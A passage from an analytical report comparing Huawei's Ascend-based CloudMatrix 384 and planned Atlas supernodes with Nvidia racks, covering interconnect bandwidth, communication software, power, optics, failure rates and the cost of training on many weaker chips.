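| About 350 GB/s | One chip, one direction, at the nominal speed of the optical modules |
| 196 GB/s | One die, one direction |
| 150 to 170 GB/s | One die, one direction, in tests |

Zuo and colleagues give bandwidth in one direction, so their 392 GB/s should be compared with 900 GB/s for Nvidia's B200. The 1,800 GB/s that Nvidia quotes counts both directions. The 350 GB/s figure follows from Patel and colleagues' count of 14 optical modules per chip. Each link has a module at both ends, so 14 modules make seven links of 400 gigabits per second. Huawei's 392 GB/s implies about 448 gigabits per second per link, probably because it includes the extra bits sent for error correction.

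*StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Huawei and several Chinese research institutions, measured transfers between dies at three distances.

| Where the two dies are | Bandwidth, one direction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| In the same chip | 210 GB/s | 0.2 microseconds |
| In the same server | 170 GB/s | 0.7 microseconds |
| In different servers | 150 GB/s | 2.1 microseconds |

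The measurements appear to be per die, and if so, the links therefore reach 77% to 87% of their rated speed. Bandwidth between servers is 12% lower than within a server, and the delay is 1.4 microseconds longer. Zuo and colleagues report smaller differences, of less than 3% in bandwidth and less than 1 microsecond in delay. Different message sizes or software might explain the discrepancy. Even by the less favourable measurements, two chips in different racks communicate almost as fast as two in one server. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, data moved between servers at a quarter of the speed it moved inside them.

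### Comparison with Nvidia's racks

When Huawei launched CloudMatrix 384, its closest rival was the GB200 NVL72. The table uses the chips' rated speeds.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the group | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | About 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 1.7 |
| HBM | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
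| Link bandwidth per chip, one direction | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.4 |
| Link bandwidth of the whole group, one direction | 151 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.3 |

The 300 petaFLOP/s is an estimate by Patel and colleagues, who call it "almost double" Nvidia's figure. The estimate is slightly high, because Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply a peak of about 750 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 289 petaFLOP/s for all 384. By either estimate, Huawei's machine is faster than Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power.

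Even in the larger group, tensor parallelism takes more communication time relative to computing time when many weak chips replace a few fast ones. In the worked example of a GPT-3-shaped model, with every chip sustaining 40% of its peak, the ratio of communication time to computing time in the forward pass is 0.19 for eight B200s. For the 24 Ascend 910Cs that match their speed, the ratio is 0.48 at the rated link speed and about 0.6 at the speed that Hu and colleagues measured between servers. Keeping tensor groups at eight chips lowers the ratio for 910Cs to about 0.15.

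Expert parallelism benefits much more, because traffic per chip hardly grows with the size of the group. For the experts of DeepSeek-V3, a 910C sustaining 40% of its peak has a ratio of 0.25 over Unified Bus, compared with 2.0 over a 400-gigabit network card. An H100 has a ratio of 0.29 over NVLink, but it can exchange tokens this way with only the seven other chips in its server, while a 910C can use Unified Bus to exchange them with any of 383 others.

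Zuo and colleagues used this in their tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model with the same architecture. They spread each layer's experts over 320 dies, one expert per die. When each user received a new token at least every 50 milliseconds, the system produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 in production, with each layer's experts spread over 144 chips. The H800's peak speed is about a third higher than the 910C's. The comparison favours Huawei somewhat, because DeepSeek's production service had to handle uneven demand, unlike Huawei's benchmark.

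With a stricter limit of 15 milliseconds per token, throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Each user then received about 67 tokens per second, which is also the theoretical maximum DeepSeek calculated for H800s connected by 400-gigabit cards. These tests measured a finished model in use, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

Nvidia's newer racks have reduced or reversed Huawei's lead, depending on the number format. The 910C computes with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 384 of them peak at about 0.58 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. A rack of 72 B300s reaches about 1 exaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia specifies about 2.5 exaFLOP/s for 4-bit training on its latest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and a link bandwidth of 1,800 GB/s per chip in each direction. That rack still has 72 chips, so Huawei continues to link more chips in one group.

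### Why the software has to change

Engineers wrote most communication software for clusters whose networks are far slower than the chips' memory. There, an extra copy in memory or a few more instructions per message hardly matter, because the chip is waiting for the network anyway. On a supernode the transfer is quick, so these overheads become a large part of the total time.

Hu and colleagues found four such overheads in CloudMatrix 384 and wrote StrataCL, a new communication library, to reduce them.

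Huawei's standard library, HCCL, copies data into its own buffer before sending it and copies the results back afterwards. When each of N dies contributes M bytes and receives the other dies' data, these copies move an extra (1 + N) × M bytes through each die's memory. A variant called HCCL-zerocopy avoids the copies, which raised bandwidth by more than 30% for transfers above 8 megabytes. But it needs the program's memory to be open to other dies, and opening it takes longer as the number of dies grows. Opening a large reserve in advance saves time but wastes 3 to 4 gigabytes per die during training. StrataCL instead opens each piece of memory in the background as soon as the program allocates it. The memory is usually open before it is needed, because the program takes several seconds to first send anything from it.

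Ring exchanges also cause delay, because they need many rounds and the dies have to synchronise in each one. For transfers of 64 kilobytes, synchronisation took about 77% of the total time. StrataCL lets every die read directly from all the others at once, which was on average more than twice as fast as the ring for transfers below 1 megabyte. Above 16 megabytes the ring was faster, because so many simultaneous reads interfere with one another.

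The distance between dies also affects transfer time. If software divides a transfer equally among a die's small processors, or cores, the cores that read from other servers finish late. The gap between the fastest and slowest core was about 43%. StrataCL reduced it to less than 5% by giving less work to cores with slow routes.

Finally, communication takes cores away from computation. A die needs 24 of its 48 vector cores to reach 95% of its link bandwidth, a much larger share than the 20 of 132 processors that DeepSeek set aside for communication on the H800. StrataCL hands the transfers to a separate copying engine on the chip. The transfers then run about 9% slower, but cores spend over 95% less time on them.

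StrataCL works within one supernode, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Huawei and Zhejiang University, covers training across several. Bandwidth between supernodes is roughly a tenth of that inside them, so the software handles the two networks differently. It uses the form of data parallelism in which each chip stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest. Inside a supernode, it sends each weight matrix separately and without extra copies, because the network handles many messages well. Between supernodes, it combines the gradients into a few large messages.

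HyperParallel-FSDP also changes when chips wait. PyTorch's standard software, as the team configured it, starts the slow sum across supernodes right after each layer's fast exchange and keeps checking whether the sum has finished. Fast exchanges for other layers may have to wait for the slow sum. HyperParallel-FSDP starts each slow sum one layer later and waits for them all only once, at the end of the backward pass, so communication between supernodes delays a step only if it takes longer than the rest of the backward pass.

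The optimiser needed changes too. Muon, which several recent large models use instead of AdamW, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so chips that hold slices of a matrix first have to reassemble it. If every chip did this, they would all repeat the same calculation. To avoid this, HyperParallel-FSDP assigns each matrix to one chip within the fast network, and that chip sends out the result. In tests with 16 accelerators, this shortened training steps by 5% to 16% compared with three other versions of Muon.

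| Software and model | Dies | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrataCL, training DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion weights) | 512 | HCCL | Up to 1.4 times as fast |
| StrataCL, same model | 512 | HCCL-zerocopy | 18% to 24% less time per step |
| StrataCL, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 192 | HCCL | 1.9 times the throughput |
| HyperParallel-FSDP, training Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | PyTorch FSDP2 | 29.7% less time per step |
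| HyperParallel-FSDP, training a dense model | 128 | Megatron, Nvidia's training software | 25.5% less time per step |
| HyperParallel-FSDP, training a model with 505 billion weights | 768 | Nothing | 421,000 tokens per second |

The newer software brings similar gains in training, at about 1.3 to 1.4 times the previous speed on the same hardware. With a speed-up of 1.4, a developer who depends on many slow chips needs 29% fewer of them for a given run.

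However, both teams include Huawei employees and tested their own software. Sun and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributes. Their largest test used 384 chips in 48 servers, which is one full supernode, so it probably never used the slow network that much of the design addresses. In that test, exchanging weights and gradients took only 2.9% of each step. The StrataCL training test used 256 chips, which also fit inside one supernode. It is therefore unclear from these tests how well training works across many supernodes.

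### The Atlas 950 and Atlas 960

In September 2025, Huawei announced two much larger successors. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD would link 8,192 Ascend 950s, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would link 15,488 Ascend 960s. Converge Digest lists their planned 8-bit speeds as 8 and 30 exaFLOP/s, with launches in the fourth quarters of 2026 and 2027. The Atlas 950 would occupy 128 racks and 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

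Both systems use UnifiedBus 2.0, whose specification Huawei opened to other companies. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of the chip, 2 TB/s of interconnect. If this counts both directions, the chip has about four times as much link bandwidth per unit of 16-bit speed as the 910C. A tensor group of 32 Ascend 950s would then have a forward-pass ratio of 0.17 in the worked example, the same as eight H100s. The Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C but suits large groups far better. These estimates are based on specifications, and real links will be somewhat slower.

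Huawei presented the Atlas 960 again on 17 September 2026, in a much smaller form. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives a maximum of 4,096 chips, up from 1,024 in the previous generation. So that previous generation, the Atlas 950, had also shrunk, from the planned 8,192 chips to 1,024.

The Atlas 960's peak speed fell in proportion to its number of chips. 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, gives 8 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 1.95 petaFLOP/s per chip. The 2025 plan works out to 1.94 petaFLOP/s per chip. Huawei therefore seems to have kept the planned chip and cut the number in each group by almost three quarters.

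Some reports of the launch mix figures from the two versions. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026) gives the system 15,488 chips but also says the new links can join up to 4,000 in one SuperPoD. The larger number matches the 2025 announcement and probably comes from it. NDTV Profit (2026) also gives 4,000, which is 4,096 rounded down.

| System | Chips | Peak speed, 8-bit | Status after the September 2026 launch |
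|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 | 0.58 exaFLOP/s | Shipped, with published measurements |
| Atlas 950, 2025 plan | 8,192 | 8 exaFLOP/s | Announced, apparently reduced since |
| Atlas 950, as Xinhua reports it | 1,024 | About 1 exaFLOP/s | In commercial use |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 exaFLOP/s | Announced, since reduced |
| Atlas 960, 2026 version | 4,096 | 8 exaFLOP/s | Announced, with chips due in 2027 |

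The reports do not explain why Huawei chose smaller groups. It may have done so because few models can use larger ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, and the 505-billion-weight model that Sun and colleagues trained has 384, so a group of several thousand chips would have many more chips than experts. Larger groups also need more switches and optical links, which can fail.

A developer can connect several supernodes into one cluster. 杨 reports a maximum of 512,000 chips, or a million with a different network layout. These are design limits, and nobody has reported a cluster that large.

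The main new technology in the Atlas 960 is near-packaged optics, which turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip to shorten their path through copper. NDTV Profit repeats Huawei's claim that the system will train models with 10 trillion weights 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. The claim probably compares equal numbers of chips, since a full Atlas 960 has about eight times the peak speed of a 1,024-chip Atlas 950. The new chip is about twice as fast, which would explain most of the gain.

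Customers cannot have tested the claim yet. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT, the version for training, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. The 960PR, for running finished models, should follow in the third quarter.

Reports also disagree about which system has sold more than 1,000 units. NDTV Profit says it is the Atlas 950, which it dates to 2025, but Huawei only announced the Atlas 950 that year. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says it is the older 910C system and describes the Ascend 950 supernodes separately. 董 and 白, and Global Times, also list the Atlas 950 separately from a total for all Ascend supernodes. TechNode's version fits the earlier sales figures best, since The Digital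 Insider reported over 300 installations of the 910C system by September 2025. A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 chips, but customers may have bought smaller versions.

So far, the claim that the Atlas 950 is in "commercial use" comes from Huawei itself. Published tests of its links or training speed, like those for CloudMatrix 384, would show whether the faster interconnect works as specified.

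### Other Chinese supernodes

Other Chinese companies have announced supernodes, most of them smaller than Huawei's. Alibaba presented the Panjiu 128, with 128 accelerators, in September 2025. Two months later Baidu announced the Tianchi 256, with 256 of its Kunlun chips, and the Tianchi 512, with 512. They were due in the first and second halves of 2026, respectively. The server maker Sugon has shown the scaleX640, with 640 accelerators in one rack. The companies reported these sizes themselves, and ranking the systems against CloudMatrix 384 would require comparable measurements of bandwidth and delay. Global Times also mentions a plan by JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That number is the size of the whole cluster, so it doesn't show how many of the chips share a fast scale-up network.

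## What the extra chips cost in power, optics and failures

The CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Besides adding to the purchase price, the extra chips use more electricity, need more optical parts and increase the training time lost when something breaks.

### Electricity for one training run

Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times the power of a GB200 NVL72 and uses 2.5 times as much per operation (2.6 in their subtitle). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces what seems to be an earlier version of the comparison, with 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's, or 3.9 times the power and 2.3 times as much per operation. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* rounds Huawei's figure to 560 kilowatts. If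 Nvidia's figure stayed at 145, the ratio of 4.1 implies about 595 kilowatts for Huawei's system. All these figures are based on one research firm's estimates, not on measurements.

A 910C in this system uses about 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, including each chip's share of the network and other equipment. The 910C uses 72% as much power as the B200 but delivers 31% of its speed.

The table applies the 559 and 145 kilowatt figures to the same job, a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations. It assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation on both systems.

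| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems needed | 44 | 26.4 |
| Accelerators | 3,170 | 10,140 |
| Power | 6.4 MW | 14.8 MW |
| Electricity for the year | 56 GWh | 129 GWh |
| Cost at $56 per MWh | $3.1 million | $7.2 million |

At 595 kilowatts per system, Huawei's total would be 138 GWh. If the 910Cs reached only 25% utilisation, the run would take 207 GWh at the original 559 kilowatts, because idle chips in a running job still draw much of their power. Cooling the building would add to every figure. The gap in electricity use is about the same with 8-bit numbers, but the 910C has no 4-bit format, so the gap would widen to nearly five times for a run that used 4-bit numbers throughout.

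### Whether China has power to spare

Patel and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because China is short of silicon but has plenty of electricity. They say China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. A designer with cheap power can accept less efficient chips and optical links in exchange for a larger group.

A million 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 1.5 gigawatts and use 13 TWh a year. That would add a little over 0.1% to China's annual electricity use of roughly 10,000 TWh.

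The evidence on prices is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that the average price in mainland China fell from $90.70 per MWh in 2022 to $56 "in some regions" in 2025. This compares a national average with prices in the cheaper parts of the country. But the conclusion holds even at $90.70, because the electricity for the run on Huawei's system would cost $11.7 million, against several hundred million dollars for the hardware.

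Local limits are more likely to cause trouble. A site needs a grid connection more than twice as large for the same training speed, and the load is uneven. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of GPUs can raise or cut their power use at the same moment, for example when they all wait for a data exchange to finish, and that the resulting swings of tens of megawatts strain the grid. Less efficient chips doing the same work would probably make the swings larger. Huawei's system also produces more heat in total, which heise online says makes cooling harder, but that heat is spread over 16 racks at an average of 35 kilowatts each, while Nvidia has to remove about 145 kilowatts from a single rack.

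### Eighteen transceivers per chip

A CloudMatrix 384 contains 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Fourteen of the 18 serve the chip's seven scale-up links. The other four probably serve its single 400-gigabit connection to the scale-out network. In a network with two layers of switches, that connection uses one cable from the server to a switch and another between switches, each with a transceiver at both ends. Tom's Hardware describes the transceivers as 800-gigabit, but its own table lists 2,800 gigabits per second of scale-up bandwidth per chip, or 400 for each of the seven links.

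Nvidia's rack uses copper for its scale-up links, so a B200 on the same kind of scale-out network needs only about four optical modules. It takes 3.2 of the 910Cs to match one B200, and together they need about 58 modules.

Copper wire weakens a signal over distance, and it weakens fast signals more than slow ones. Faster links therefore need shorter cables. At current speeds, a plain copper cable reaches a few metres at most, enough for one rack.

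Google's TPU accelerators also have copper links within a rack of 64 chips and optical links beyond it, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains. But they need only 1.5 optical links per chip, compared with seven for a 910C. Each TPU connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and only the 96 links on the outer faces of a 64-chip block leave the rack.

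The grid makes this saving but has less bandwidth over longer distances. The two halves of Google's largest system, which has 9,216 chips, can exchange 76.8 terabytes per second in each direction. The two halves of a CloudMatrix 384 can exchange about 75, with one twenty-fourth as many chips. The grid works well for exchanges between neighbours, such as a ring all-reduce, but Huawei's design is much better for the all-to-all exchanges of expert parallelism.

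### What newer optics save

A conventional transceiver contains a signal processor that cleans up and retimes the electrical signal before it is converted to light, and again after it is converted back. The linear-drive modules in CloudMatrix 384 leave out this processor and rely on circuits in the switch or accelerator to correct the signal. This reduces power use, cost and, slightly, delay, but it leaves less margin for error, and engineers have to tune the whole link together.

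*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) puts the power draw of an 800-gigabit pluggable module at 17 watts. If a conventional 400-gigabit module draws half that, 6,912 of them would draw about 59 kilowatts, or a tenth of CloudMatrix 384's total. If leaving out the signal processor halves the power again, the optics account for about 5% of the total. Most of the system's extra power must then go to the accelerators and switches.

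With near-packaged optics, as in Huawei's planned Atlas 960, the electrical signal crosses less copper, so it needs less power and less correction. Repairs are harder, though, because a technician can pull a failed pluggable module out of its socket in minutes but has to open the machine to reach a part mounted beside the chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), which covers optics inside the chip's package, suggests building in spare lasers that take over when one fails.

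### When a network needs another layer

The scale-out network grows faster than the number of chips whenever it needs another layer of switches. A standard three-layer tree of switches with k ports each connects k³/4 chips and has k³/2 cables between switches, according to the formulas in Yoshizawa (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters*. A two-layer tree connects k²/2 chips with the same number of cables between switches. With 64-port switches at full bandwidth, this gives:

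| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of chips | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| Switches per 1,000 chips | 47 | 78 |
| Cables per chip | 2 | 3 |
| Transceivers per chip, if every cable is optical | 4 | 6 |

If a developer replaces 2,048 fast chips with 8,192 slow ones, the number of chips rises fourfold, but the number of switches rises almost sevenfold, from 96 to 640, and the number of cables about sixfold, from about 4,100 to 24,600.

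This jump is avoidable if each slow chip needs only a quarter of the bandwidth, because one switch port can then serve four chips over slower cables, and two layers of switches are enough for all 8,192 chips. DeepSeek's separate network planes avoid the third layer in a similar way. A developer who wants full-speed links on every slow chip would lose that speed by sharing ports, and would need extra network cards to add planes.

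### How often large clusters fail

Ordinary training stops when any one chip stops, so interruptions become more frequent as the cluster grows. While training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, and switches and cables caused 35.

Per chip, this is one failure in 5.8 years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 30 minutes.

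To limit the damage, developers regularly save the state of the model, called a checkpoint, and return to the latest one after a failure. Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work, on average half an interval per failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

**interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)**

With this interval, saving and repeated work together take a share of the time equal to √(2 × save time / mean time between failures). The table assumes that each save halts training for one minute.

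| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 186 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 10% | 26% |
| Further loss if each restart takes 10 minutes | 5% | 33% |

Using four times as many chips doubles the share of time lost to checkpoints and quadruples the share lost to restarts. A developer can reduce the checkpoint loss by saving faster, for instance by copying the model to ordinary memory and writing it to disk while training continues. If each save halts training for five seconds, the checkpoint loss falls to 3% for the smaller cluster and 7% for the larger. Meta spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so each save must have halted training for much less than a minute.

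Assuming a constant failure rate per chip gives only a rough estimate. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which implies a failure rate per chip about six times Llama 3's. A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which is a lower rate per chip than Llama 3's. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. The paper puts the actual interval at that size at 18 minutes, so very large clusters may fail considerably more often than simple scaling predicts.

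Some faults slow the job down without stopping it, so they do not appear in counts of interruptions. *TrainMover* also cites a study in which the network slowed 40% to 50% of large training jobs, by an average of 15% to 35%. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns due to congestion.

### How much the optics add

Estimates of network failures vary widely. *MCCL* repeats a calculation in which each link between a network card and a switch fails once in five years, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure within half an hour. Meta's network failed far less often, with 35 switch and cable failures, or one every 37 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every six hours.

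The network's reported share of all failures also depends on the operator and which failures it counts. According to *SHIFT* (2025), Alibaba attributes 15.8% of its training failures to the network (9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optics), while Microsoft's Azure puts the network's share at 8.3% in its InfiniBand clusters. The paper also notes that optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables.

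Huawei uses many more optical links per chip. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, calculates the possible effects by comparing two designs for a system of 8,192 Ascend accelerators. One connects all of them through switches and relies on optical links, as CloudMatrix 384 does on a smaller scale. The other, UB-Mesh, links each accelerator directly to its neighbours, mostly with copper.

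| Expected failures per year | Switched, mostly optical | UB-Mesh, mostly copper |
|---|---|---|
| Copper cables | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Optical cables | 574 | 1.6 |
| Switches | 45 | 82 |
| Total | 633 | 89 |
| Mean time between network failures | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |

Optical links account for 91% of the failures in the switched design. Its network would fail about five times as often per chip as Meta's did. That difference is plausible because Meta's GPUs used optics only for the scale-out network. If Ascend chips otherwise failed at the Llama 3 rate, the switched design's network would raise the total failure rate by roughly 40%.

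The figure of 1.6 optical failures a year for UB-Mesh looks too low. The design removes 93% of the optical modules, which should leave about 40 failures a year. The network would then fail every 69 hours, still only a fifth as often as the switched one. In Huawei's simulations, UB-Mesh loses at most 7% of training speed.

Faster repairs can improve availability nearly as much as fewer failures. With Huawei's existing average of 75 minutes per repair, the optical network would be available 91.6% of the time and UB-Mesh 98.8%. *UB-Mesh* describes monitoring software that locates a network fault within 10 minutes and moves the job within another three. With 13-minute repairs, the optical network's availability would rise to 98.5%.

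### Recovering faster

Operators can prevent many failures by removing bad hardware. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) calculates that excluding the worst GPUs from a cluster of A100s and H100s would have raised the average time between errors from 67 to 190 hours per server. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes excluding machines that had failed before from a cluster of several thousand GPUs, because such machines tended to fail again after repair. This policy and fixes for recurring faults reduced the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, and the cluster spent 99% of its time on useful training.

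New kinds of accelerators start out less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on what it calls early-life hardware, with up to 2,048 accelerators per job. At first, operators restarted failed jobs by hand, which took 2.5 hours on average. Four months later, automatic detection and recovery had cut this to under 10 minutes, and the share of accelerators available for work had risen from 86.3% to 98.3%. A developer who moves to a new domestic chip should expect a similar period of poor reliability.

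Restarting takes longer as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up connections between 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, compared with about 200 seconds for 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left only eight minutes of each 18, or 44% of the time, for training.

One remedy is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs, and restart only the replica that fails. If a GPU fails, its replica drops out and the others keep training. To rejoin, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one while the rest work on the next batch. The returning replica contributes a gradient of zero for that batch, so the shared update leaves every replica with the same weights.

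In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the halt after each failure from 10 minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%. A three-minute halt in every 18 minutes would leave 83%, and the missing replica's work probably explains the difference. The effect on model quality was small, but the team checked it with only 256 GPUs. The method also needs more memory, since every replica stores the whole model. To make room, Meta moved part of the optimiser's data to the servers' ordinary memory, and a developer short of high-bandwidth memory would have to do the same.

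Google keeps spare hardware inside the machine. Its 9,216-chip system has 144 racks, and four jobs of 2,048 chips each use only 128 of them. If a rack breaks, optical switches can connect one of the 16 spares in its place without anyone moving a cable. Jouppi and colleagues report that training Gemini 2.5, which ran on several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centres, made useful progress 93% of the time. Training the first Gemini model, on a smaller scale, did so 97% of the time.

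ByteDance's recovery system also reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The latest version of *TrainMover* needs about 20 seconds per interruption on 1,024 GPUs because standby machines complete their setup in advance. Skilled operators therefore now lose little at around 10,000 chips, but losses remain a serious problem at 100,000.

Huawei's customers have some of the same tools. *ElasWave* (2025), which its developers deployed on a cluster of Ascend 910Bs, saves a copy of the model's state in memory after every step. It removes failed chips from their communication groups in less than a second, then redistributes the work among the rest. Huawei's documentation page *Process-Level Online Recovery* lists the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD among the systems that can recover from a network fault without restarting the whole job. This recovery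 fails if the fault occurs while the chips are still setting up their links.

These sources describe how quickly Ascend systems can recover, but not how often the chips fail. If a cluster of 10,140 Ascend 910Cs failed at the rate seen in Llama 3 training, it would stop every five hours. It would be available 80% of the time if each repair took 75 minutes, and 96% if each took 13 minutes.

### Cost per unit of useful compute

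The price of fan-out is lowest when the slow chips are otherwise as good as the fast ones. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, examines such a case. Nvidia's planned B30A would have half the speed and memory bandwidth of a B300 and cost slightly less than half as much. IFP estimates that twice as many B30As would need 1.1 times the spending on servers, 2 times the spending on networking and 0.8 times the spending on energy. Servers make up 71% of the cost of a typical training cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the total is

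**0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24**

or 24% more for the same peak speed. The energy figure is the weakest, because IFP derived it from the power ratings of H20 and H200 servers. If both clusters used the same amount of energy, the total would be 26% more.

An Ascend 910C is a worse substitute, since it also delivers less speed per dollar and per watt. The comparison below prices the same run of 10²⁶ operations on B200s and on 910Cs. It assumes the following:

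- Both clusters use 16-bit numbers, reach a utilisation of 40% while training and would finish in a year without failures.
- A B200 costs $45,800, IFP's average for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A 910C costs $26,000, which follows from IFP's estimate that a $22,500 B30A offers 2.9 times as much performance per dollar.
- A complete server costs 1.25 times as much as its accelerators, as with Nvidia's H200.
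- Networking costs $15,300 per chip on both clusters, which is 19/71 of the cost of the Nvidia servers.
- The hardware lasts four years, and electricity costs $56 per MWh.
- Chips fail at the Llama 3 rate, each save takes one minute and each restart takes 10.
- Buildings, cooling, staff and financing are left out.

| | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,170 | 10,140 |
| Servers | $181 million | $330 million |
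| Networking | $49 million | $155 million |
| Hardware cost per year | $58 million | $121 million |
| Electricity | $3 million | $7 million |
| Time lost to failures | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Cost of the run, including lost time | $64 million | $145 million |
| Cost per 10²⁴ useful operations | $0.64 million | $1.45 million |

On these assumptions, useful compute costs about 2.3 times as much on 910Cs. Electricity makes up only about 5% of the cost on either cluster, so even if it were free for the 910C cluster alone, that cluster's run would still cost more than twice as much.

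The networking figure is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a 910C, with its 18 transceivers, has the same network cost as a B200. *UB-Mesh* estimates that the network accounts for 67% of hardware cost in Huawei's switched design for 8,192 accelerators and 20% in the mostly copper design. Applying these shares to the 910C cluster gives a cost 1.9 to 4.5 times that of the B200 run.

Utilisation matters about as much. If the 910Cs reached 25% while the B200s stayed at 40%, the developer would need about 16,200 910Cs to stay on schedule. The larger cluster would also fail more often, and the run would cost about $244 million, 3.8 times as much as on B200s.

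## What has been trained on clusters of weaker chips

Despite these drawbacks, several Chinese developers have trained language models on domestic accelerators. Their largest runs with published figures took about 10²⁵ operations each, roughly a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B in 2024. But several of the best-known Chinese models of 2026 show signs of having been trained on Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China.

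### Runs on Ascend chips

For a long time, Chinese developers rarely trained models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The speech-recognition company iFlytek was reportedly the first to train a language model entirely on domestic hardware, with Spark 3.5 in January 2024. Its reasoning model Spark X1 followed a year later.

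*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that the research arm of state-owned China Telecom trained on 8,000 Ascend chips in a Shanghai data centre. The largest is a dense model, which uses all of its 115 billion weights for every token, and it was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster belongs to the generation before CloudMatrix 384. If its chips were 910Bs running at 30% of their peak, the run would have taken about three months.

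China Telecom could not have relied on data parallelism alone. Each batch held about 6 million tokens, or some 730 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so on average 11 chips had to share each sequence. The model's dimensions suggest the resulting communication was manageable. Blablová and Rahman list 392 GB/s of interconnect for the 910B, counting both directions. In a tensor group of eight 910Bs, communication in the forward pass would take about 11% as long as computation, compared with 17% for the eight H100s in the worked example. The 910B's links are less than half as fast as the H100's, but its arithmetic is slower by about the same factor, and TeleChat's layers have more weights for their width than GPT-3's.

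Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Huawei also trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. It needs far less compute per token than Pangu Ultra, so even training it on 20 trillion tokens would take fewer than 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

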